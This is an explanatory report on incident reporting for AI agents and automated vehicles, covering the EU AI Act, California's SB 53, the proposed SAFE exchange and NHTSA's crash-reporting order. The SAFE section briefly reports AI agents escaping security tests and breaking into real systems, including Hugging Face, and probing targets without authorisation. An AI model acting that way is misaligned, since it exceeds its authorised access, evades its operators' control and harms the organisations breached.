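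The UK's Automated Vehicles Act has the clearest duty to monitor, because it provides for "no-user-in-charge" journeys, on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for the driving. On these journeys, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, even if no passenger reports them. The Act also requires the government to monitor how self-driving vehicles perform and to publish annual reports. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

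UN Regulation No. 157 covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. Manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents that the system causes after the cars are sold, and report critical ones to the authority that approved the system. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a draft regulation for automated driving in general that sets more detailed duties to monitor vehicles in service. Regulation No. 157 does not apply in the US, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

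### A test case: 300 cancelled orders

Suppose an online shop runs an AI purchasing agent unmonitored overnight. The agent misreads a stock file and cancels 300 customers' orders. The customers get refunds, assume the goods have sold out and buy them elsewhere without complaining.

None of the laws in the table would require anyone to detect or report this failure. Buying and selling ordinary goods is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses. The American laws concern catastrophes and the developers of frontier models, and the other two cover vehicles. If the agent had also destroyed customers' records, EU data-protection law might require the shop to notify a regulator, but again only after the shop learned of the loss.

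If the agent were classed as high-risk, its provider and the shop would have to monitor it, and reasonable monitoring should pick up 300 unusual cancellations. They still would not have to report them. The Commission's draft guidance counts "unexpected system behaviour" as an incident or malfunction, but the AI Act requires a report only for a *serious* incident. The closest category is serious harm to property. Under the draft, the seriousness of the harm depends on whether the damage leaves property unfit for its purpose, whether the property can be restored and how the loss affects people's livelihoods. Cancelling an order does not damage the sofa, and the shop can restore the order.

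The outcome depends more on what the agent does than on how badly it fails:

| What happens | Must anyone look? | Must anyone report? |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's agent cancels 300 orders | No | No |
| The orders were for medicine, and a customer who went without it ends up in hospital | No | Possibly the provider of the underlying model, if it learns of the case |
| A welfare agency's high-risk system wrongly stops 300 people's benefits | Yes, once the delayed rules apply | Only if it seriously harms someone or infringes fundamental rights on a large scale |

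Limiting reports to serious harm is sensible because, as the draft guidance argues, authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. But the limit applies to each incident separately, and harm from an unattended agent can build up through many small failures. If the same fault cancelled 300 orders at each of 1,000 shops, 300,000 customers would be affected, and no shop would have a reportable incident.

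A law could reasonably require a shop to count such failures without reporting each one. The shop could check a random sample of cancellations every month, keep the result and give a regulator the total on request. The AI Act's monitoring duties come close to this for high-risk systems, but none of the laws above requires it for ordinary commercial agents.

### The SAFE proposal

In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a way for companies to share information about incidents without a new law (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*). The draft followed the cases, including the break-in at Hugging Face, in which AI agents escaped from security tests and reached real systems.

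Members would report an incident if an AI system accessed or exploited another organisation's system without authorisation, or breached confidential information. They would also report certain near misses and cases where an agent kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no authorisation. They would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days "when appropriate", and an update on repairs within 90 days.

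SAFE would cover some incidents that the laws miss. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires a report when there is harm, but not for a security compromise alone. SAFE's members would have to report an agent that broke into a company's server even if it copied nothing and left. The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a member could not withhold a report because the model thought it was in a simulation, as one of Anthropic's models did.

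Members would have to preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and other evidence. These records would help investigators once someone had found an incident, but Axios describes no duty to search for one. The rule on continued probing applies only after the operator becomes suspicious. The scheme would not cover the 300 cancelled orders, because the shop's agent acted on the shop's own system and revealed nothing confidential.

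### What an agent incident report should contain

A short form that asks for the date and a description of the harm is a poor way to record an agent's failure. The cause may be an instruction or a file that the agent read many steps earlier. In September 2026 Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and companies to work out what reports of security incidents should include. Their central recommendation is to describe the whole sequence of events that led to the incident. Several of the items they list would also help to explain the cancelled orders:

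| Item in the report | What it could reveal about the cancelled orders |
|---|---|
| Messages, reasoning and actions in order | When the agent decided to cancel, and why |
| Source and version of outside data | Whether the stock file was wrong or the agent misread it |
| Tools available and tools used | Whether the agent needed the power to cancel orders in bulk |
| Autonomy as designed and in effect | Whether a person was supposed to approve the cancellations, and whether anyone did |
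| Identity used for each action | Whether the agent acted under an employee's account or its own |

The item on autonomy would be especially useful for studying unattended operation. Wang and colleagues could not sort their 695 incidents by whether the agent was running in the background, because the reports seldom recorded it. A mandatory field for whether anyone was watching the agent would solve that problem for future incidents. The field would have to record what happened in practice, since an agent designed to wait for approval may effectively run unsupervised if its user approves everything without thinking.

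Ezell and colleagues also propose sorting the causes into three groups. *System factors* come from how the developer built the agent, *contextual factors* from its task, tools and information, and *cognitive errors* from its mistakes in understanding or carrying out the task. If the stock file was out of date, the shop should repair the file. If the agent misread a correct file, the developer may need to change the model, and other shops may have the same problem. Someone reading a report that describes only the harm could not tell which of these had happened.

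The expert study offers well-informed proposals, but nobody has yet tested whether such reports help investigators find causes more often. Two of the researchers combined the contributions, and not every expert endorsed every part. The study also leaves open which fields should be mandatory and how much activity before and after an incident an operator should log. If a form takes two days to complete, staff have another reason to decide that an incident is not reportable.

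### Penalties for silence or protection for reporting

The case for penalties is that companies have strong reasons to stay silent. An incident report can lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and a suspended permit, and a company that reports its failures may lose business to a competitor that hides them. Voluntary schemes therefore tend to attract companies with little to hide. Even a mandatory scheme needs a way to punish omissions, as shown by the case of Cruise, which paid about $2.1 million in penalties for incomplete reports.

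SB 53's reporting requirements are legally binding, so a developer that ignores them breaks California law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that whistleblower protections then apply. An engineer who knows of a hidden incident can report it even if no user saw it, but whistleblowers can disclose only what someone in the company has noticed.

The case for protecting people who report mistakes comes mainly from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The US aviation regulator then set up a reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the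 agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the regulator may still record the violation. The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that protection makes people willing to report. That total doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented, and nobody can calculate an error rate from the reports because nobody knows how many pilots didn't report.

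An Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE is modelled on NASA's system, but SAFE has no formal safe harbour (a rule that shields those who report from legal consequences). The alliance is relying instead on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing information about threats. Another Nvidia executive reported "very little pushback", but willingness to join is weak evidence that a member would report an embarrassing incident nobody else knows about. NASA's system takes reports from individuals, who can describe a mistake without their employer's permission, while SAFE's reports would come from organisations, whose lawyers would probably read them first.

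Aviation is also a weaker argument against penalties than it first appears. NASA's protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and US airlines must report accidents separately. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, protect reporters, and require identifying details to be removed. These rules still allow punishment for gross negligence and deliberate violations. Similarly, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act creates inspectors who investigate incidents to improve safety, not to assign blame, while other parts of the Act penalize companies that withhold safety information.

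The two approaches can reinforce each other. In the earlier example, if outsiders exposed only 1% of failures, a fine had to exceed $5.5 million per failure to make looking worthwhile. If protection reduced the cost of each report from $50,000 to $5,000, looking would cost $200,000 + 40 × $5,000, or $400,000, and the threshold would fall to $1 million, which is SB 53's maximum fine per violation. Protection should not cancel the customers' right to compensation, because a company could then avoid paying for the harm by being the first to report it.

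Protecting operators that report failures also does little to help an operator that has found none. A regulator could instead reduce penalties only for operators that review their logs to an agreed standard and find the failure that way, so an operator that had switched off its monitoring would not qualify.

### Publication or confidentiality

The best argument for confidentiality is that it produces fuller reports. Logs can contain customers' messages, trade secrets and unrepaired security flaws that others could exploit. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to underreporting, and cite verification under the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. An attacker might even cause an incident to force the victim to disclose confidential information in its report.

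California's SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential by exempting them from the state's public-records law, according to the Legislature's summary of the bill. Members of the public can also submit reports. The state will publish an anonymised summary each year, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. With so few frontier developers, anonymity will be hard to maintain. If the summary described one loss of control at a company that makes coding agents, many readers could guess which company it was. The state may respond by publishing so little detail that other developers learn nothing useful.

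Supporters of publication can point to the Atlanta school bus video and the break-in at Hugging Face, both of which prompted other organisations to search their own records. If either case had been kept confidential, the search that followed might not have happened. Outside researchers also need published reports to check whether a regulator is acting on what it receives.

Victims of a failure have a separate claim to be told about it. A confidential report to a regulator doesn't help the shop's 300 customers, because they still don't know that an AI agent cancelled their orders. SAFE's order of disclosure, affected organisations first and the public later, is sensible, but it should also include affected individuals.

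Much of the conflict is about detail, and a regulator can publish less of it than it receives. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend replacing narrative text with standard categories broad enough that each contains several reports. A regulator could publish the type of system, the type of harm, how the failure was discovered and whether anyone was watching the system at the time. Investigators would keep the logs. The published records would have too little detail to explain a particular failure, but researchers could use them to count the reported failures that no human witnessed.

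## How the US crash-reporting order works

The crash-reporting order is the only national requirement in the US to report crashes of vehicles with driving automation, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research body that insurers fund. NHTSA issued it on 29 June 2021 as Standing General Order 2021-01. Because it is an order to named companies rather than a regulation, NHTSA could write it and amend it three times without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs.

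### What the older reports missed

Carmakers were already filing quarterly early-warning reports with NHTSA. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains why these revealed little about automated driving. A manufacturer had to report a death only if someone outside the company had made a claim or alleged a defect. Small manufacturers did not have to report injuries, and companies that only operated driverless cars did not have to report anything. The reports also did not identify which vehicles had an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance.

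If a robotaxi had killed a pedestrian in January 2021 and the family had made no claim, neither the car's maker nor its operator would have had to send NHTSA an early-warning report. If the family had made a claim, a report might have arrived months later without showing that the car was driverless. By then it could have been too late for NHTSA to send its crash investigators.

The original order went to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). An amendment in August 2021 left the order's substance unchanged, but amendments in April 2023 and April 2025 changed it. The current text, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. NHTSA kept the order's structure and eased many of the duties, although some people had expected the new administration to repeal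 the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

### Which crashes count

Under the order, a *crash* is a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. An automated car counts as involved if it contributed to the impact, even if it touched nothing. For example, it is involved if it brakes for no reason and the driver behind swerves into a wall. Companies do not have to report near misses, because a near miss involves no impact.

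The system must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts. At 65 mph a car covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so the order includes some crashes in which a human had been driving for a while. NHTSA defends the long window in its notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), saying that handing over control takes time and drivers can be confused about who is in control.

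The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association, wants crashes to be reportable only if the system was in use within five seconds of impact, as in a UN regulation on driver assistance. That would exclude crashes in which the driver takes control ten seconds before impact because the system has steered into a dangerous position. IIHS has a better solution. It wants companies also to record the level of automation in use immediately before impact, so that researchers can separate the crashes that happened under manual driving.

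*Notice* is information about a crash, in any form and from any source inside or outside the company. The order's examples include vehicle reports, media reports, customer complaints and lawsuits. An allegation counts as notice, and the company cannot wait until it has verified the facts. A company does not have notice if it knows of a crash only from another company's report under the order and has nothing materially different to add.

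This definition covers almost any information that reaches a company, but it does not require the company to seek any. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash when federal investigators contacted it after a month. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data. The deadline for each report was counted from the day Ford heard about the crash.

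Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require companies that can receive data from their cars or monitor the cars' performance to identify crashes as well as report them. NHTSA replied that notice of a crash already includes information from any source, not only telemetry. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about information a company could collect but doesn't.

It is harder to say whether a company has notice of a crash when telemetry reaches its servers but nobody reads it. The order counts "vehicle reports" as a source of notice, so a company would have a weak argument that an unopened crash alert was not notice. The answer is less clear for raw sensor data from which an engineer could have worked out that a crash had happened.

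Only companies on the list attached to the order, called *reporting entities*, have to report. The 106 companies listed in 2026 include carmakers, suppliers of automated-driving hardware and software, and operators of driverless cars. Private owners, independent dealers and government bodies do not have to report, and a new robotaxi company does not have to until NHTSA adds it to the list and serves it with the order.

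### Deadlines, confidentiality and penalties

For the most serious crashes, a company has five calendar days from notice to file a report. The deadline applies to both automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance if any of these things happens:

- someone dies
- someone goes to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle strikes a *vulnerable road user*, meaning a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or anyone else outside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels
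- an air bag deploys in any of the vehicles

For automated driving systems, a crash also qualifies if any vehicle needs towing.

Companies must report less serious crashes only if they involve an automated driving system. The report is due by the 15th of the month after the company receives notice of the crash, which gives it between 15 and 45 days. A crash qualifies if the company reasonably expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. Crashes with less damage also qualify if the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck another vehicle or an object. This mainly leaves out crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated car and does little damage.

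If a company learns something materially new about a crash it covered in a five-day report, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. The rule covers nine items on the form, including the worst injury alleged, whether the system was engaged, and the narrative description of the crash. Monthly reports need no updates. But if the company later learned that someone in one of those crashes had gone to hospital, it would probably have to file a five-day report, because the crash would then meet the stricter criteria for five-day reports.

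NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's public guide, says that companies do not have to take further steps to gather details. A company can therefore enter "unknown" for an injury and never update the entry unless someone sends the company the information.

Companies can claim confidentiality for three fields: the name of the automation version, whether the car was operating in conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative. They must justify each claim and, for the narrative, mark the specific words they want withheld. NHTSA keeps the information from the public until its chief counsel decides on the claim. Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be confidential. The argument is especially strong for crashes without witnesses, because the company's narrative may be the only account.

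A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty. Each violation can cost it as much as $27,874 a day, and the total for a connected series of violations is capped at $139,356,994. One report that was 100 days late could in theory cost about $2.8 million. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million for failing to mention in its reports that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian. The current order expires on 24 April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it.

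### Three examples

For example, an empty robotaxi scrapes a parked car on the night of 3 September and does $600 of damage. This is a crash because the robotaxi hit and damaged property. Nobody is hurt and neither car needs towing, so the five-day rule does not apply. The damage is below $1,000, but the robotaxi struck another vehicle, so its operator must file a monthly report. If the robotaxi alerts its operator that night, the report is due by 15 October.

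If the robotaxi's software doesn't register the scrape, the operator has no notice of it and so has no duty to report it. If the parked car's owner found a neighbour's video and complained to the operator in November, the operator would have to report the scrape by 15 December. An owner who assumed a human driver had done it would probably never contact the operator.

A driver using Level 2 assistance hits a barrier, and the car is towed away. No air bag deploys, nobody is hurt, and the car hits no pedestrian or cyclist. The manufacturer does not have to report this crash, however expensive the damage, because the towing criterion and the monthly reports apply only to automated driving systems. The original order would have required a report within one day, and the 2023 version within five days.

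If a driverless car stops across a street and delays an ambulance for four minutes, its operator does not have to report this, even if the patient dies as a result, because there was no physical impact. If the ambulance hit a parked car while squeezing past, the driverless car might have contributed to a crash, and its operator would then have to file a monthly report if the damage was likely to exceed $1,000. NHTSA can still investigate obstructions under its general powers, and its July 2026 letter to the industry concerned cases of this kind.

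### What changed in 2025

The table compares the original rules, from NHTSA's 2021 announcement, with NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) and the current version.

| Event | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | 1 day, with an update at 10 days | 1 day, with an update at 10 days | 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 1 day if involved | 1 day if involved | 5 days if struck |
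| Air bag deployment only | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Towing only, automated driving system | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Towing only, Level 2 | 1 day | 5 days | No report |
| Other crashes, automated driving system | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with the $1,000 threshold and its exceptions |
| Several companies know of one crash | Each reports | Each reports | Usually one reports |
| Nothing to report that month | Nil report | Nil report | No report |

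NHTSA gives practical reasons for replacing the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. Such informal contact can be unreliable, as when Cruise's staff briefed NHTSA without describing the dragging. But a company still has to file a written report and can face a penalty for omissions, so NHTSA probably loses little by waiting the extra four days.

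The narrower rules on minor crashes are more debatable. Suppose a cyclist runs a red light, a robotaxi brakes sharply, and the car behind bumps into it, causing $700 of damage. Under the 2023 rules, the operator had one day to report this because the cyclist had allegedly influenced the driving. Now the operator doesn't have to report it. NHTSA says it wanted to filter out crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car, and that minor "fender benders" are less likely to provide useful information.

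A hundred such bumps could show that a software update makes cars brake for no reason, even though a single one may show little. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, but it relies on the more severe cases, consumer complaints and media reports to expose such a fault. The carmakers' alliance, by contrast, wants NHTSA to exclude minor damage entirely. It argues that even a slight bump can cost more than $1,000 when a car is covered in sensors.

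NHTSA also eliminated the other large category, duplicate reports. A driverless car's manufacturer, software developer and operator may be three different companies, and all three once had to report the same crash. NHTSA found that the extra reports added little and sometimes made it unclear whether there had been one crash or two. Each company must now either report the crash or ensure that another has, and must still report if it has materially different information.

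The change also removed a useful check. Before, if a developer reported a crash and the operator did not, NHTSA could ask the operator why. Now that each crash needs only one report, it is normal for the operator not to file one, and NHTSA may never learn of a crash if each company wrongly believes the other reported it.

### When a company files nothing

Until June 2025, every company on the list had to file a report each month. If it had no new crashes and no updates, it filed a "No New or Updated Incident Report" by the 15th. Companies now file only when they have a new crash or an update to report.

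Suppose that in one month 30 of the 106 companies report crashes, 74 file nil reports and two file nothing. Under the old rules, NHTSA could call those two. Under the current rules, the 74 would also file nothing, making 76. Some had no crashes, but others may not have heard about theirs, may have decided that they did not qualify, or may have failed to report them. NHTSA cannot tell these cases apart from its files.

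A nil report did not prove that a company's cars had not crashed, because a carmaker that collected no crash data could truthfully report that it knew of no crashes. But a company that filed a nil report while knowing of a reportable crash made a false statement to its regulator, which is riskier than staying silent. The form also gave someone at each company a reason to ask every month whether the company had learned of any crashes.

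A lack of reports is even harder to interpret because companies do not have to report how far their cars have driven. A company that files nothing may have driven a million miles without a crash, or may not have driven at all. NHTSA has told a few companies on the list that they need not report because they are not currently doing anything the order covers, but it does not name them in its public guide.

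NHTSA looks for missing reports by reviewing police reports, media coverage and consumer complaints. These checks work best for crashes that somebody witnessed. If a robotaxi scrapes a parked car at night and nobody sees it, the crash might not appear in any of these sources.

NHTSA estimates that the categories of paperwork it eliminated, which appear to include nil reports, took companies 5,639 hours a year. At its average labour cost of about $126 an hour, that is a modest saving of roughly $710,000 across the whole industry. An annual statement could restore much of the check at lower cost. Each company would confirm that it had reported every qualifying crash it knew of, and state how many miles its automated cars had driven. That would require 106 forms a year, compared with up to 1,272 under the monthly system.

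### The 2026 renewal

The order also needs separate approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which the Paperwork Reduction Act requires before a federal agency can collect information from the public. OMB gave the order a six-month emergency approval on 30 June 2021, according to NHTSA (2021), and approved a three-year extension on 6 March 2023.

On 4 March 2026, with the three years almost over, NHTSA announced in an earlier notice, also titled *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), that it would seek an "extension" of a "currently approved" collection. By 26 May it was asking for the "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed. Nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid OMB number, so a company that failed to report a crash that spring might have a defence. NHTSA's published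 data run to 15 May, so at least some companies kept reporting.

NHTSA received fourteen comments, four of them from one person. Most supported the renewal but asked for changes. The agency left the order unchanged and asked OMB for another three years.

| Proposal | Who made it | NHTSA's response |
|---|---|---|
| Report miles driven each month, by location | IIHS | No, because the order is an early warning and not a way to compare companies |
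| Publish one up-to-date record per crash | IIHS | It will consider ways to present the data better |
| Restrict redactions in narratives | IIHS and Consumer Reports | It must follow confidentiality law, but will keep reviewing companies' claims |
| Stop requiring reports on Level 2 systems | Alliance for Automotive Innovation | No, because these reports have informed numerous investigations |
| Allow five business days instead of five calendar days | Alliance for Automotive Innovation | No, because companies can file early to avoid weekends |
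| Verify reports independently | Other commenters | No, because it would delay reports and add to the burden |

Because NHTSA refused to collect mileage, people outside the agency cannot turn the crash counts into crash rates. NHTSA itself can still demand mileage from a company it is investigating. IIHS also asked for a clearer distinction between remote operation, where a person controls the car from elsewhere, and remote assistance, where a person only gives it guidance. That distinction would help show how many crashes happened with no human driving, either in the car or remotely.

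Carmakers complain mainly about the cost. NHTSA expects companies to file 9,574 reports and updates a year, at two hours each, for a total cost of about $2.4 million, or some $22,000 per company. The alliance replies that companies must also review every crash they hear about to decide whether it qualifies. It notes that manufacturers submitted about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year under the early-warning rules from 2018 to 2022. This is a fair criticism of the estimate, but an extra hour for each of those 18,000 would add only about $2.3 million. The burden will grow, however, because Level 2 systems were available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year.

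NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It announced a proposal while the 2023 version was in force, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, but in May 2026 it still described the rule as planned. Unlike the order, a regulation would not expire in 2028, and a future administration could not withdraw it as easily. Writing the regulation would also reopen the questions that NHTSA declined to consider when it renewed the order, and the agency has invited evidence on the 30-second window.

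Other federal work on automated vehicles would not replace the order. The administration is developing requirements for how the vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A separate planned rule, listed in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda, would set out ways to assess automated driving systems, including measures to track their safety.

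The carmakers' alliance says it would support a national database if the law barred states and cities from requiring separate reports. NHTSA also wants to replace what it calls a patchwork of state rules. Without separate state reports, companies would have fewer forms to complete, but outsiders would lose an independent list to check the federal one against.

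## How good the US crash data are

NHTSA publishes the reports it receives under the crash-reporting order in spreadsheets that it updates every month. When it released the first data in June 2022, NHTSA warned that nobody could use them to compare manufacturers' safety. People still count the reports, because there is no other national record of these crashes.

Comparing crash rates can give the opposite of the right answer if only one of the counts includes minor crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crashes of level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. With nobody in the driver's seat, Waymo's cars had 372 crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles. Counting only those that a driver might have reported to the police, their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles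 for human drivers in the same areas. Counting all 372 raises Waymo's rate to 7.4, which is 83% above the human rate, but most of these crashes were bumps that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

### Crashes the maker never hears about

A company can report only the crashes it knows about, and it most often learns of them through telemetry. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) on Level 2 systems notes that a maker whose cars transmit crash data automatically may therefore report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, even if its cars are no worse. If the second maker added similar telemetry, its count would rise even if its cars crashed no more often than before.

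This bias should be smaller for driverless fleets. The operator usually owns the cars, monitors them through a data link and gets them back at a depot, where staff can see a dent. NHTSA expects companies to report crashes of automated driving systems promptly and in detail. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and many record little about whether driver assistance was on. The maker may never hear of a crash unless the owner reports it, and the owner may not mention the driver assistance.

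Tesla has better data links than most makers of Level 2 cars, but it still misses many crashes. NHTSA described the gaps in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, published in April 2024 when it closed its investigation of Autopilot, one of Tesla's Level 2 systems. A crashed Tesla can send data only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna still works. Even then, Tesla largely receives data only for crashes that set off an air bag, a seat-belt tensioner or the device that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. In 2021, air bags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

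The order does not cover every crash that police record, so that 18% is not Tesla's reporting rate. But a driver can go to hospital after a crash that set off none of these devices, and Tesla would have to report that crash if it knew about it. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot active that Tesla's telemetry had missed, but did not say how many.

Telemetry can also miss the worst crashes. Koopman writes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data because the car was so badly damaged. (FSD is Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that is also Level 2.) US Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal write in a letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), that Tesla's safety report acknowledges that poor connections and damaged equipment can affect which events Tesla captures.

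Most of the other Level 2 makers that NHTSA questioned for the Autopilot investigation relied mainly on customers' claims to learn of crashes. This probably helps to explain why Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of all Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an article on the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. Electrek believes that Tesla owners also drive more miles with driver assistance than any other maker's customers. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the 85% comes from mileage, how much from telemetry and how much from the quality of the system. The reports almost certainly undercount Level 2 crashes and probably overstate Tesla's share of them.

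### Late reports and the Tesla audit

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA began an audit of Tesla's compliance with the order. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 reports that raised concern and describes crashes that Tesla reported several months or more after they happened. The order required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. Tesla filed many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

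The deadline for reporting a crash starts when the company has notice of it. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter of 25 September, NHTSA therefore asked Tesla when it first had notice of each crash. Tesla had given the source of its information in some reports as "Other: Internal Data Process Review". For these crashes, NHTSA asked what each employee had done to discover them and when the first employee heard of them.

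NHTSA had early information suggesting communication problems in one or more of the cars' modules, excluding modules damaged by the crash itself. It asked Tesla which parts were responsible and which reports they affected. It also asked for a list of every system outage since August 2021 that might have affected reporting. Tesla's answer could force NHTSA to decide whether telemetry that nobody has read counts as notice. Tesla would have a much better defence if the data had never left the cars.

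More seriously, the letter also cited allegations NHTSA had received that customers had told Tesla about crashes with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving active, and that Tesla might not have reported them. NHTSA demanded a list of all such crashes, with the date of each claim and any injuries. On 10 October it reissued the letter without that demand, and instead asked Tesla to explain how it handles complaints and lawsuits, particularly when its telemetry does not support the allegation. This request is weaker because a description of the process doesn't show how many crashes the process missed.

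NHTSA's October letter went further in other respects. The agency asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which a newspaper had covered in September. It also asked whether Tesla had finished searching its "older data", meaning records from sources that should have alerted the company to reportable crashes but had not. Tesla's deadline to answer moved from 6 to 21 November 2025. NHTSA does not appear to have published Tesla's answers or any findings, and in October 2026 Electrek still described the company as under investigation over its reporting.

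A company that is slow to recognise a crash may also be slow to repair the cause. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from a separate investigation, describes a fatal crash on 28 November 2023 involving a Tesla using Full Self-Driving. Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024, 212 days later. The next day, it began developing an update to the software that detects when glare, dust or something similar is blinding the cameras, though the timing doesn't prove that the report prompted the update. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to underreporting.

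The 123 reports are about 3% of the crashes Tesla has reported, so they make little difference to the total. Late reports distort trends more. Suppose a maker has 100 crashes every month and reports 20 of them six months late. Each of the latest six months will show only 80 crashes, which looks like a 20% improvement. Sorting by filing date doesn't help, because a batch of old reports then looks like a surge in crashes. NHTSA publishes the month of each crash and the date of each report, so readers can measure past delays, but not how many reports are still to come.

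### Duplicates, non-crashes and wrong labels

Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records described only 977 separate incidents, so counting records would have overstated the number of incidents by 73%. Some duplicates were updates, and others came from two companies reporting the same crash. For example, General Motors and Cruise both reported Cruise's crashes, and the contractor that supplied Waymo's test drivers also reported crashes that Waymo had reported. Duplicates therefore inflated some companies' counts more than others'. Since June 2025, usually only one company has had to report each crash, so the number of records could fall even if the number of crashes didn't.

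NHTSA gives related reports a common identifier, but it is sometimes missing or wrong. IIHS has asked the agency to keep the identifiers consistent between releases. Teoh and colleagues also want each identifier to cover all reports of a crash, not just one company's, and want the most complete record to be marked. They removed the duplicates themselves and acknowledge that they may not always have kept the best record.

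They then excluded almost a quarter of the 977 incidents:

| Reason for exclusion | Incidents | Share of 977 |
|---|---|---|
| Not on a public road | 88 | 9.0% |
| Not a crash | 76 | 7.8% |
| A person was driving | 107 | 11.0% |
| At least one of the above | 239 | 24.5% |
| Narrative missing or too incomplete to judge | 2 | 0.2% |
| Left for analysis | 736 | 75.3% |

The first three rows add up to more than 239 because some incidents are counted in more than one row. The "not a crash" group included incidents in which a car ran over small debris or was hit by a parking gate arm. If a safety driver took over only to avoid an imminent collision, the researchers still counted the automated system as driving.

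Most of the remaining 736 incidents were minor. The three authors read the company's narrative of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on it. At least two of them had to agree, and when no two did, they settled the case by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577, so 22% were possibly police-reportable.

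This test is subjective, but the researchers could check it because some reports mention that police were investigating or had supplied information. Such reports made up 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases, which suggests that the judgements were reasonable.

Vague narratives made the work harder. IIHS told NHTSA that "minor damage" seemed to mean a scratched bumper in some reports and something like a broken rear windscreen in others. The first would usually be a "no" and the second might be a "yes", so vague wording could make the count too high or too low. Injury details were worse in the early Level 2 data. By May 2022, NHTSA had reports of 392 crashes but knew the severity of injuries in only 98, so any count of injury crashes from those data is a minimum.

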